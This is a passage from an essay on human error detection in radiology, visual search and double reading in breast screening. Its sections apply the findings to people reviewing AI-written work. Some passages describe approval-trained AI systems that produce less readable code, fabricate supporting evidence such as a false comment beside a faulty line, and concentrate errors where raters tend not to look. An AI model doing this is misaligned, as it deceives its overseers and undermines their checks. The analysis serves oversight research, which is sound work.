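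The 600-millisecond cut-off is based on the idea that people quickly move on from a spot where they notice nothing, so a longer look means that something caught their attention. If so, search and recognition errors are perceptual misses, and decision errors are cognitive ones. By this count, 55% of misses are perceptual and 45% are cognitive, a larger cognitive share than in the audits.

The two sets of figures are less comparable than they look because they classify different errors. Suppose a radiologist looks at a nodule for a full second, decides it is a blood vessel and does not report it. An eye-tracking study would class this as a decision error. An auditor would find a visible nodule missing from the report and would normally call the error perceptual. Auditors call an error cognitive mainly when the radiologist reported the finding but misinterpreted it, whereas Kundel and Nodine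 counted nodules that readers had failed to report.

Suppose an audit finds 100 errors, of which 70 are unreported abnormalities and 30 are abnormalities that the radiologist reported but misinterpreted. If the 70 divide in the same way as the missed nodules, the radiologist never looked at 21 of them, looked briefly at 17 or 18, and looked at length at 31 or 32 before dismissing them. Together with the 30 misinterpretations, those dismissed after a long look make about 61 errors of judgement, even though the audit would record 70% of the errors as perceptual. The 61 is only an illustration, because missed lung nodules on old films may not be representative of a hospital's errors. But an audit can't show that most errors happen because radiologists fail to notice things.

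Asking the radiologist would not settle it either. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else might have looked.

### How firm the three classes are

The boundary between recognition and decision errors has drawn the most criticism. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, argue that different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognise, so a single cut-off may put many misses in the wrong class. Researchers also disagree on the cut-off. Mello-Thoms and colleagues used 1,000 milliseconds, which would reclassify a miss after an 800-millisecond look from a decision error to a recognition error.

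A long look can also mean the reader is struggling to make something out. Brunyé and colleagues point to a study of chest X-rays in which readers looked longer at harmless spots they wrongly reported than at real nodules they correctly reported. Viewing time thus seems to reflect difficulty at least as much as recognition.

Kevin Berbaum, who has studied missed abnormalities since the 1990s, tried to avoid using a dwell-time cut-off by having radiologists describe their search aloud as they read chest X-rays. Judged by what they said, fewer misses were decision errors than dwell time had suggested. Many of the long looks had apparently not led to a conscious decision. However, the radiologists also missed fewer abnormalities when they talked, so the method changed the behaviour it was meant to measure. It may also undercount decisions, because people do not voice every thought.

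The definition of a search error has a similar weakness. People take in some information from the area around the point they are looking at, and how much depends on the target. In one experiment that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiographs appeared for 300 milliseconds, long enough for only one look. Moving the nodule five degrees from the point of gaze halved the detection rate. Someone whose gaze passes four degrees from a nodule may therefore have some chance of seeing it, but a miss would count as a failure to look under Kundel and Nodine's rule.

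The proportions also vary with the type of image. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors are the most common type in lung screening with chest X-rays, but are relatively few with computed tomography (CT), which shows the body as a stack of thin slices. This is probably because nothing overlaps in a slice, so an abnormality is easier to judge once the reader has found it. In a simulated flight through a CT image of the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors.

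Reviews of this research differ on how often readers fail to look at a lesion. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a survey of studies on lung cancer reading, concludes that misses in which the reader never looked at the lesion are rare. Wu and Wolfe suspect that they are becoming more common with CT, because there is so much more to look at. They cite a study in which radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue, though that part contained 75% of the nodules.

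Kundel and Nodine's percentages are therefore best taken as results for one task under one set of definitions. Their more general finding has held up better, since readers in most of these studies had looked at a large share of the abnormalities they missed, often more than half. So a record that someone looked at something is weak evidence that they checked it.

### Missing more after finding one

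In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that a reader who has found one abnormality is more likely to miss another in the same image. They named this "satisfaction of search" because they thought readers felt satisfied with the first find and stopped too early. Adamo and colleagues report that the effect can account for up to a third of errors in some kinds of reading.

A low catch rate for second abnormalities does not establish the effect, because people tend to find the easiest abnormality first and those that remain are harder on average. This could explain part of the drop from 78% to 40% in the bone X-rays that Bruno described. To address this problem, Berbaum's group made two versions of the same chest film, one with a simulated nodule added, and compared how often readers reported the original abnormality. Because the films were otherwise identical, a lower catch rate on the version with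 the nodule had to come from the nodule. Psychologists who study the effect with simple letter displays have introduced their own corrections, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The original explanation has less support. In Berbaum's first test of it, radiologists spent as long on films with several abnormalities as on films with one. Samuel and colleagues found shorter searches, but their radiologists had at most 30 seconds per film and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. Those radiologists had also looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In a later chest X-ray study by Berbaum, very few misses were search errors, while 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors. Results for abdominal images were mixed, and in some types of examination readers had mostly not looked in the right place when they missed an abnormality.

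Two other theories have some support. One is that finding an abnormality prepares the reader to see more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage check, people missed the fewest second items when the two items were identical, such as two pistols. The other theory is that keeping the first find in mind uses up attention or memory. In a letter search, people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared once they found it. In some studies of digital chest X-rays, readers who saw the added nodule reported fewer real abnormalities but also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests they used a stricter criterion for reporting an abnormality.

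When people review AI-written work, an obvious mistake may draw their attention away from a subtle one. The letter experiments suggest correcting the obvious mistake, then rereading the work from the beginning. In one experiment, people who saw a display again without the first target found the remaining target as often as when it had always been alone. Adamo and colleagues say that medical imaging still needs research on removing or covering abnormalities that readers have already found.

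### Missing what one is not looking for

People can also miss something large and plainly visible because they are looking for something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known experiment on it in radiology, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not notice it.

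The radiologists spent nearly six seconds on the five slices that contained the gorilla, but they looked at the gorilla itself for only 329 milliseconds on average. Wu and Wolfe therefore consider most of these misses recognition errors. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) report in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that more than half of those who missed the gorilla looked directly at it. Some of the others may never have looked at it, which would make their misses search errors.

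In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) raise the objection to Wolfe's own earlier experiment that radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla in a lung. They do have reason to look for an unexpected cancer, because they know that a scan taken for one reason may show another disease, and they are expected to report it. The paper adds that in a similar test, people watching a ball game do notice the gorilla if they have been told to look out for one.

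Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, answered the objection by using real disease. Fifty radiologists, half of them trainees, marked lung nodules on a series of CT scans. The last scan also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 centimetres across, visible on 17 of the scan's 66 slices. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the scan had shown signs of either. Thirty-three of the 50 had missed the tumour and 15 had missed the lymph nodes. The lymph nodes were inside the chest wall, but the tumour was outside it, where people searching the lungs have little reason to look.

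A second group of 30 radiologists read the same scan with a broader instruction, which was to tick the abnormalities present from a list that included lung nodules, a breast mass, enlarged lymph nodes, pneumonia and a blocked artery in the lung. Only one of the 30 missed the tumour, and three missed the lymph nodes. Nobody ticked either for a normal scan that they also read, so the group were not simply readier to tick boxes.

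This is good evidence that the tumour was easy to see for anyone looking for it. It is weaker evidence about what a broad instruction achieves, because the list named both abnormalities. The second group also took the test online and did not have to mark the scan's 11 nodules individually, so the study cannot separate the effect of being told what to look for from the effect of an easier task. Both results come from a single scan.

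Hults and colleagues question whether the tumour is a case of inattentional blindness. Strictly, the term covers only things that people have no reason to expect, and a radiologist has some reason to expect disease outside the lungs. Hults and colleagues concede that the label makes no difference to the patient, but it may affect how to prevent such misses. People who score well on tests of attention also tend to be better at finding things they know may be present, so an employer could select for that ability. The same tests hardly predict who will notice something they have no reason to expect. For such cases, Hults and colleagues suggest a further review by people with different expectations or goals.

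Experience does not seem to help much either. The radiologists who caught the breast tumour averaged 12.8 years of experience, and those who missed it averaged 12.1. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 studies from various fields and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Expertise may even make misses more likely. In Robson and Tangen (2023), *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. The researchers think this is probably a by-product of skill, because experts learn to filter out what is irrelevant to the comparison.

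How an instruction describes the target also matters. Wolfe and colleagues had 12 people search displays of everyday objects for three particular items, such as one specific rabbit, and for anything from three broad categories, such as furniture. The searchers had memorized all six targets, but they missed 27% of the objects from the categories and only 9% of the particular items. When only a fifth of the targets came from the categories, the miss rates were 37.5% and 5%. The task was far simpler than reading a scan, but the result suggests that a reviewer told to look for "any other problems" is more likely to miss a problem than one looking for that specific problem.

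### Showing people where they have looked

If readers miss things by not looking at them, it might help to show them which areas they have not yet covered. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, tried this in four experiments with students. In three, the students searched for one small figure in crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures. In the fourth, they searched for a letter T among L shapes. The target was present in a tenth of the displays. In most conditions, an eye tracker controlled a semi-transparent grey cover that showed which parts of the display the student had looked at.

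| Task and feedback | Catch rate without feedback | Catch rate with feedback | False alarm rate without feedback | False alarm rate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo: cover lifts where the student looks | 65.3% | 75.5% | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Waldo: cover falls on areas already viewed | 65.9% | 53.4% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| Waldo: cover lifts automatically, area by area | 71.0% | 59.1% | 21.9% | 27.0% |
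| Letters: cover falls on areas already viewed | 34.7% | 32.2% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Letters: cover lifts where the student looks | 34.7% | 36.9% | 2.3% | 6.4% |

The first version of the feedback looked promising, since students searched for longer, found more targets and raised fewer false alarms. The next two versions made performance worse. When areas turned grey after a visit, students gave up on pictures without Waldo after 19 seconds instead of 30, and they returned to visited areas much less often. Each area contained several figures, so a student could look at one, move on and miss Waldo in an area that had turned grey. Peltier and Becker switched to letters so that each area would contain only one item. The feedback then made no significant difference to accuracy.

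These were students, and radiologists might use the same information better. But the second experiment shows a danger in tracking coverage. The display marked an area as done once the student had looked at part of it, which gave the student less reason to go back. Wu and Wolfe cite work by Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski in which a different kind of feedback did help. It showed radiologists the places they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything, so they could reconsider them.

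Looking at every part of an image may not be a sensible goal. Radiologists look at less of each image as they gain experience, and Wu and Wolfe compare this to searching a kitchen for a pepper grinder without checking the floor. The habit saves time as long as abnormalities appear in the usual places. Training an AI on raters' approval could make the same habit riskier for people who review its output, by favouring errors in the places that raters have learned to skip.

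### Three ways to miss one faulty line

The same three kinds of miss can occur in code review. Suppose an AI system has rewritten an online shop's refund software, changing 12 files. One wrong line makes the program record a refund as paid even if the bank rejects it. Anna, Ben and Carla each review the change and approve it.

Anna never opens the file because its name suggests a list of settings and she is short of time. This is a search error, and a tool that blocked her approval until she had opened every file would at least have put the line in front of her.

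Ben opens all 12 files and reads the faulty line, but he makes a recognition error. He is checking whether the program calculates the amounts correctly, and the line has nothing to do with amounts. Anna's tool would not help him and might even reassure him by showing every file as reviewed. A specific question, such as what the program does when the bank rejects a payment, would help more. It would take him back to the same line with a different purpose, much as the list of abnormalities did for the radiologists. A general reminder to watch for bugs would probably do less.

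Carla stops at the line and sees that the program ignores the rejection. She thinks it over and wrongly concludes that another part of the system must retry failed refunds overnight. This is a decision error, and neither of the other remedies would correct it. She has already opened the file, and if someone asked her what happens when the bank rejects a payment, she would confidently give the wrong answer. She needs evidence, which she could get by running the program with a simulated rejection and checking what it records. Having to write down why she let the line pass might also help, because a colleague who knew the system could then correct her.

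When the customers complain, the shop's records will contain only three approvals. A manager who concludes that the reviewers were careless might make everyone open every file, which would help with Anna's miss but not with Ben's or Carla's.

An AI system trained on approval could make any of these misses more likely. Wen and colleagues found that programs were less readable after RLHF, which could lead to more misses like Ben's. They also found invented evidence in their question task. The equivalent in code would be a false comment, beside the faulty line, that another program retries failed refunds overnight, which would confirm what Carla already believed. Wen and colleagues measured only which outputs evaluators accepted, so their results do not show whether the evaluators overlooked the errors or saw them and explained them away.

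## Random misses and repeatable misses

Suppose Anna and Carla review the refund software again a month later. Anna has more time, so she may well open the file she skipped and find the faulty line. Carla still believes that another program retries failed refunds, so she will probably approve the line again. Anna's miss was random (researchers say "stochastic"), meaning it may not recur when the same person sees the same case again. Carla's was repeatable ("deterministic"), meaning it recurs whenever she sees that case. This difference determines how much a second look by the same person helps. Both perceptual and cognitive misses can be random or repeatable, since a person may overlook the same faint spot every time, or misjudge something once when tired.

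### Showing each display twice

Nobody can tell from a single miss whether it was random or repeatable. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, therefore showed people every display twice. Participants looked for a T among Ls turned at various angles and pressed one of two keys to report whether they had found one. Half the displays contained a T. The researchers shuffled the two copies of each display among hundreds of other trials, so in the first experiment the copies were about 200 trials apart on average.

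The analysis uses three shares of the displays that contained a T: the share a person missed on the first showing (P1), the share missed on the second (P2), and the share missed both times (P12). If all misses are random, missing a T once makes the person no more likely to miss it again, so P12 = P1 × P2. If all misses are repeatable, P12 equals the smaller of P1 and P2, which is its maximum. Someone who misses 20% of the Ts on each showing would miss 4% of them both times if the misses are random and 20% if they are repeatable. A value in between indicates a mixture.

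### Estimating the mixture

To find the proportions, Li and colleagues assume that a share d of the targets is unfindable for a given person, who misses them every time. The person can find all the others, but misses them at random with a probability of s1 on the first showing and s2 on the second. This gives three equations:

P1 = d + (1 − d)s1

P2 = d + (1 − d)s2

P12 = d + (1 − d)s1s2

They are easiest to solve by counting the targets that the person found. The share found on the first showing is 1 − P1, which equals (1 − d)(1 − s1). The share found on the second is 1 − P2, or (1 − d)(1 − s2). The share found both times is 1 + P12 − P1 − P2, or (1 − d)(1 − s1)(1 − s2). Multiplying the first two shares and dividing by the third leaves 1 − d, and therefore

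d = (P12 − P1P2) / (1 + P12 − P1 − P2).

The random miss rate on the first showing is s1 = (P1 − P12) / (1 − P2), which is the share of the targets found on the second showing that the person had missed on the first.

Take someone who misses 20% of the targets on each showing and 10% on both. Then d is 0.06/0.70, or about 0.086, and the random miss rate is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. For 1,000 targets, the model predicts the following:

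| | Repeatable misses | Random misses | Total missed | Total if all misses were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one look | 86 | 114 | 200 | 200 |
| After two looks | 86 | 14 | 100 | 40 |
| After three looks | 86 | 2 | 88 | 8 |

Repeatable misses make up 43% of the misses after one look but 86% of those that remain after two. The second look finds 100 more targets, and the third finds only 12.

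The model simplifies real searching by treating each target as either unfindable or exactly as easy to find as the rest. The same three miss rates would arise if a person had an even chance of missing 40% of the targets and never missed the other 60%. The formula would still give a d of 0.086, even though no target was unfindable. Only further looks could distinguish the two situations. After a third look, 5% of the targets would remain unfound instead of 8.8%, and after ten looks, almost none would remain instead of 8.6%. Since Li and colleagues showed each display only twice, a positive d in their data means that people are much more likely to miss some targets than others, but it does not prove that they would go on missing those targets forever.

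### Clear letters and faint letters

In the first experiment, 20 psychology students at the University of Manchester searched for white letters on a plain grey background. Their misses were almost all random, and d was not significantly different from zero. But even a small d matters. If someone misses 10% of targets and d is only 0.01, a tenth of their misses on a first look are repeatable, as are more than half of the misses that remain after a second look.

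Li and colleagues then replaced the plain background with a noisy pattern that roughly imitated the texture of a mammogram, and varied the letters from black to white, so that some hardly stood out. In two experiments with 21 people each, the misses were a mix of random and repeatable ones, and d was clearly above zero. The repeatable misses came mainly from faint Ts, which were harder to see but not invisible. Misses of high-contrast Ts remained largely random.

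A search can be difficult without producing many repeatable misses. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) had people look for Ts in displays of bright letters that were hard to tell apart because the two strokes of each letter crossed slightly. In one experiment, where some letters stood in tight clusters of four, people missed 31% of the Ts inside clusters and 22% of those outside. In a second experiment, the strokes crossed further and people missed 44% of the targets.

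Wolfe and colleagues estimated the proportion of repeatable misses by measuring how far P12 lay along the line from the all-random prediction to the all-repeatable one. By this measure, about 30% of the misses were repeatable for Ts in clusters and 20% for the others. In the harder second experiment, the figures were about 20% with 18 letters on the screen and 11% with 36. (The measure is not the same as d. In the worked example above it gives 37.5%, whereas the model of Li and colleagues gives 43%.)

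They explain the random misses by proposing that people do not process everything near the point they are looking at. The eyes stop three or four times a second, and a person can check roughly one letter every 50 milliseconds, so there is time for about five or six letters before the eyes move on. If more than that are nearby, some go unchecked, and chance may determine which ones. A crowded display would then produce more misses without making any particular T especially likely to be missed again.

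Wolfe and colleagues conclude that looking twice could remove many misses. With 18 letters in the second experiment, people missed 41% of the Ts on the first showing, 36% on the second and 20% on both. If all the misses had been random, they would have missed only 15% both times. Li and colleagues' formula gives a d of about 0.12 for these averages, which means that roughly 60% of the Ts missed on both showings were repeatable misses. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the averages combine careful and careless people, and careless people miss more on both showings. Still, repeatable misses can make up most of what remains after two looks even when most misses on the first look are random.

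### Highlighting every candidate

Li and colleagues also tested three ways to reduce misses, each with the noisy displays and a new group of 20 people. Half of the displays included an aid on the second showing. In one experiment, a yellow dot jumped to a random place every half second to draw attention there. In another, an outlined square a third as high as the screen spiralled outwards from the centre, and participants were told to follow it. In the third, a small yellow square surrounded every letter, whether T or L.

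The dot and the moving square had no measurable effect on misses. The squares around the letters reduced misses, mainly repeatable ones. Random misses did not change significantly. In a manuscript version of the paper, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe call the aids "mindless AI" because none of them could tell a T from an L. But highlighting the letters requires a system that can locate all the candidates, whereas the dot and the moving square needed no information about the display.

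Highlighting also slowed people down. On displays without a T, people who saw the same display again unaided were 0.6 seconds faster than before, while those who saw it with highlighting were 0.5 seconds slower. Li and colleagues suggest that a stricter routine might work where accuracy is worth the delay. They mention that military surveillance officers used to divide aerial photographs into a grid and mark off each part they had examined. They also cite an experiment by Nartker and colleagues, in which people searched for some specific objects and some broad categories, such as any animal. Strengthening people's memory of the categories did not help, nor did giving them a separate response for each type of target. Making people record on a full checklist whether each target was present reduced misses but made the search much slower.

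*Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025), a follow-up study, tracked students' eyes in two experiments, with 20 students in each, to find out why highlighting worked. The yellow squares might have led people to letters they would otherwise have skipped, or helped them recognise letters they would have looked at anyway.

In both experiments, highlighting reduced misses only for the faintest Ts, which differed from their background by 15 of 255 levels of grey. Without highlighting, people's gaze usually came less close to the Ts they missed than to the Ts they found, which suggests that they never looked directly at the ones they missed. With highlighting, their gaze came much closer to the faint Ts, including those they still missed, and also came closer to the faint Ls. Highlighting had apparently removed search errors, and most of the remaining misses of faint Ts were recognition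 errors.

People also looked at each spot for less time when the letters were highlighted, so the squares may have made the letters a little easier to recognize. But the squares seem to have helped mainly by directing people's eyes to the right places. In the second experiment, random misses also fell, though most of the reduction was again in repeatable misses. Highlighting added less time to the search than it had online. It did not significantly slow the search for faint Ts in either experiment, but it did slow the search for clearer Ts in the second.

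The eye-tracking results help explain why the moving square failed, and perhaps also why Peltier and Becker's grey covers did. Both drew attention to an area, and a person can look at an area without noticing a faint letter in it. A square around each letter marks the exact spot to check.

### The target and the state of the searcher

A faint T on a noisy background might be hard to find because of the letter itself or because the whole display is confusing. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) compared these explanations by putting two Ts in some displays. Twenty-two people saw each display twice. When both Ts were clear, people missed at least one on both showings in 4.8% of displays, about as many as random misses would produce. When one T was clear and the other faint, they did so in 17.8% of displays.

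If the display as a whole caused the misses, people who missed one of its Ts on the first showing should be more likely to miss the other on the second. People missed a different T each time in 4.9% of the displays with a faint T, close to the 4% expected by chance. They missed the same T both times in 12.8% of those displays, compared with an expected 6.8%. Hulleman and colleagues conclude that repeatable misses come from the target and not from the scene around it. If the same is true of written work, moving a hard-to-spot error to a tidier document would do little to expose it. But the experiment varied only how faint a letter was, and an error in an argument can be hard to see for reasons that don't apply to a letter search.

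Misses that are random with respect to the target can still depend on when the person looked. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reanalyzed several earlier experiments and found that misses occurred soon after other misses more often than chance would predict. This suggests that people go through periods in which they are more likely to miss things, perhaps because their minds wander. The effect was smaller or absent in experiments that gave people feedback, possibly because the feedback ended these periods.

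This affects when to schedule a second look. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, displays usually reappeared many trials later, when a participant's attention might have recovered. A reviewer who rereads a page immediately may still be in the same state and may repeat even a miss that would not recur the next day. Wolfe and Choi point out that people doing real searches often get no reliable feedback about their errors, the condition under which the clustering was strongest.

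### Radiologists reading the same films again

Most participants in these experiments were students or paid volunteers recruited online, and half of the displays contained a target. Radiologists have far more training, and a far smaller share of the images they read contain cancer. Direct evidence on how often radiologists repeat their own misses is scarce, but Yerushalmy had the five specialists read the standard chest films a second time, two to three months after finishing all four sets. One of them had missed, on his first reading, 22% of the films he called positive on his second.

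That figure has the same form as s1, the share of targets found on the second look that the person had missed on the first. If every film this specialist reported on the second reading showed signs of tuberculosis, his random miss rate was 22%. Some were probably false alarms, which would make the true rate lower. We can't calculate d from his readings, because we don't know how many abnormal films he passed both times. Li and colleagues could count such misses because they had placed every T themselves.

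Ciatto's repeated readings of breast images cannot be used to separate random misses from repeatable ones, because the radiologists knew more about the cases each time. They might have kept missing a cancer they noticed only on the third reading if they hadn't been given the extra information.

Radiologists may miss things at random for the same reason as people searching for letters, though the evidence is indirect. Wolfe and colleagues cite a study of experts reading mammograms. Even when an expert's eyes were right beside a lesion, the next look landed on it only about half the time. People searching for a T behave in much the same way. Both groups usually come back later and find the target, but when they don't, they miss something they were able to see.

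The letter searches are least informative about errors of judgement, or decision errors. Once someone has recognised a T, there is no doubt about what it is, and Li and colleagues describe decision errors as extremely rare in their task. Yet decision errors were the most common kind in Kundel and Nodine's research on lung nodules. They may well be more repeatable than other misses, because a reader who wrongly believes that a certain kind of shadow is harmless will probably still believe it at the next reading. None of the repeated-display experiments tested this.

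### Reviewing again after selection

Training a model on human approval is somewhat like checking for the same error many times, because raters judge thousands of outputs and many contain the same kind of error. If raters miss that kind at random 40% of the time, they still mark it down the other 60%, and training discourages it. Training doesn't discourage an error that raters miss every time. Raters' misses should therefore be more repeatable for the errors that survive training than for those the model made at the start.

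Repeatability describes whether one person misses the same case again, but training responds to how many raters judge many similar cases. If one rater always overlooks an error but the others catch it, training will soon remove it. The argument therefore applies only to errors that most raters habitually overlook.

Suppose that before training, a reviewer's misses match the worked example. Of 100 errors, the first review catches 80, the second catches another ten, and further reviews by the same person can never bring the total above 91. Now suppose that this reviewer can never find 60% of the errors that remain after training, and still randomly misses 12.5% of the findable ones in each review. Of 100 such errors, the first review catches 35, the second catches another four, and further reviews by the same person can never bring the total above 40.

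This could easily lead the reviewer to underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose the second review starts from an unmarked copy and catches 35 errors, about 31 of them the same as before. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from this kind of overlap, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. The same calculation (35 × 35 / 31) gives an estimate of about 40 errors in total. The two reviews have found 39 between them, so the reviewer concludes that about one is left, when there are actually 61. The estimate leaves out errors that the reviewer is unable to find, just as the ecologists' estimate leaves out fish that never enter the net.

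Repeating the same review is therefore a good way to catch random misses, particularly after a break, but a poor way to catch repeatable ones. To catch more of those, the reviewer has to look in a different way. The closest equivalent to the yellow squares would be a tool that marks every citation, figure and assumption in an AI-written paper without judging which are wrong. It might help reviewers who tend to skip those places, but it would do little for someone who checks a citation and wrongly decides that it supports the claim. It also would not have exposed the seven omissions that every AI system overlooked in Litvak's psychology papers, because there was nothing on the page to mark. A checklist of what a paper should contain seems more promising for omissions, since the reviewer has to look for each item and record whether it is there.

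## What a second human reader catches

Another way to find an error that one person keeps missing is to have someone else check the work. Breast screening programmes in Europe, Australia and New Zealand routinely use double reading, in which two people interpret every woman's images. The programmes' records show how often the second reader finds a cancer that the first passed as normal.

### From two readings to one decision

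The second reader can see the first reader's decision in unblinded double reading, but not in blinded double reading. "Independent" double reading can mean either, because some Dutch researchers use the word for unblinded reading, while English ones use it for two people working separately.

Programmes also need a rule for disagreements. The simplest is to recall the woman if either reader wants to. Other programmes have the two readers discuss the case and reach a consensus, or send it to a third reader or a panel for arbitration. Sweden and Norway also discuss the women whom both readers flagged, whereas most English centres recall them straight away.

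The rule for combining two readers' decisions makes a large difference to how many women are recalled. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration reduced this to 4.08%, which is below the first reader's rate. Even so, of the 7,055 cancers the centres found, 627 had been flagged only by the second reader.

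According to the English programme's *Arbitration guidance*, an arbitrator can only reduce false alarms and recalls, not raise the catch rate. An arbitrator sees only cases that a reader has flagged, so a cancer that both readers passed never reaches arbitration. But an arbitrator can lower the catch rate by overruling a reader who correctly flagged a cancer.

### The Dutch count

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Thirteen radiologists, who each read at least 10,000 examinations a year, did the reading. The reading was blinded, and the programme recalled every woman either reader flagged.

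| | First reader | Added by second reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13% and the number of false alarms by 23%. Of the women the first reader recalled, 21% had cancer, compared with 13% of the women only the second reader recalled.

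Some of this gain may come from the recall rule rather than the second reader. Recalling a woman whenever either reader is suspicious works like a looser criterion, and the study didn't compare double reading with a single reader using a looser criterion. Coolen and colleagues add that radiologists might read differently if they had no colleague to catch what they missed.

### The catch rate on another reader's misses

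The 13 per cent gain from a second, equally well-trained radiologist looks small, but how good it is depends on how many cancers the first reader missed. The second reader caught 82 of those, and both readers missed another I, so the second reader's catch rate on the first reader's misses is 82/(82 + I).

Coolen and colleagues traced 162 interval cancers in the two years after screening. Both readers had also passed six cancers that were found only because the mammographer, who takes the images, flagged them and a supervising radiologist agreed, so I is 168. The first reader caught 616 of 866 cancers, or 71%, and missed 250. The second caught 82 of those 250, or 33%. At the first reader's rate, the second would have caught 178. The second reader can be just as good as the first and still catch a smaller share, because the first has already caught most of the easy cancers.

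However, the calculation counts every interval cancer as a miss, and some of them could not have been seen at screening. Van Bommel, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Interval breast cancer characteristics before, during and after the transition from screen-film*, reviewed interval cancers from the same region. Among 139 women who had had two digital screens, two radiologists classed 28% of the cancers as missed and 14% as showing minimal signs. They could find nothing on the screening image for the other 58%. Applying these shares to the 162 interval cancers, and keeping the six that the mammographers flagged, gives the following estimates:

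| Interval cancers counted as misses | Cancers missed by both readers | First reader's catch rate | Second reader's catch rate on the first's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 168 | 71% | 33% |
| Those with at least minimal signs | 75 | 80% | 52% |
| Only those classed as missed | 51 | 82% | 62% |

The lower two rows are rough estimates because they apply proportions from one group of women to another. The reviewing radiologists also had the diagnostic images, so hindsight may have led them to count too many cancers as visible, which would make the second reader look worse. However, none of the rows includes cancers that both readers missed and that were found only at the next screening round, which makes the second reader look better.

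English data include those cancers. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) counts a woman as having cancer if doctors found it at the screen, before the next one or at the next one, which in England is three years later. Among previously screened women, 5,577 had cancer by this definition, and the first reader recalled 2,775 of them. The second reader recalled 92% of those 2,775 but only 12% of the 2,802 whom the first reader had passed. Many of these cancers must have been invisible or absent three years before they were found, so the 12% greatly understates the second reader's skill. But because the second reader did not know which women the first had passed, and recalled slightly more of the women with cancer overall (52% against 50%), the difference between 92% and 12% comes from the cancers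 and not from how hard the second reader looked.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used 95 cancers that screening had already found, so somebody had been able to see each one. Four radiologists acted as second readers and could see the first reader's marks, about half of which came from an AI system. They kept 303 of the 316 correct findings and caught 20 of the 52 misses, or 38%. That percentage is imprecise because the 52 misses involved only a small number of different cancers. It would probably have been lower if the set had included cancers that every reader in the original screening had missed.

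This evidence suggests that a second radiologist catches between a third and 60% of the visible cancers that the first one misses. The figure depends on what counts as visible, but under every definition it is well below the radiologist's general catch rate.

People who review the output of an AI system trained on human approval are in much the same position as the second reader, so a catch rate measured on ordinary errors would probably overstate how well they catch the errors that remain after training. Their task may be even harder, because an error that survives training has usually got past many raters, while the second radiologist looks at what one colleague missed on one occasion.

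### Hiding the first reader's decision

A second reader who knows the first decision may go along with it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) looked for this in the records of 1,119,191 English women, about a third of whom had a second reader blinded to the first decision. At a woman's first screen, if the first reader had recommended recall, the second did so in 74.7% of cases when unblinded and 69.8% when blinded. If the first reader had passed the images, the second recommended recall in 2.3% of cases, whether blinded or not.

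So second readers seem to copy some of the first reader's recalls but not, on average, the decisions to pass. That is mildly reassuring about catching misses, but the evidence is weak. Nearly all the women the first reader passed had no cancer, so a tendency to also pass the few who did would hardly change the 2.3%.

A second reader who copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman removes a check on false alarms. In England, disagreements go to arbitration, but two recommendations to recall usually lead straight to recall. Centres recalled 3.96% of women after blinded reading and 4.16% after unblinded reading, and a slightly larger share of the recalled women had cancer when reading was blinded (22.1% against 20.6%). The overall catch rate was almost the same, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

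Blinding may not fully explain the lower recall rate. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader would be blinded, even though they had no earlier decision to copy. Centres that blind their readers may differ in other ways, such as having more experienced staff. Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference in recall at six centres that used both methods, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

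Blinding made a bigger difference in the Netherlands than in England. Klompenhouwer and colleagues, whose results Cooper and colleagues summarise, studied a Dutch programme that alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded second reading and recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. The catch rate was 83% with blinding and 76% without, and the recall rate was also higher with blinding. Because the programme alternated monthly, differences between centres are unlikely to explain these results. The contrast with England makes sense if blinding mostly produces more disagreements, because the Dutch programme recalled women after every disagreement, while in England an arbitrator can still decide against recall.

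### Overruling the reader who was right

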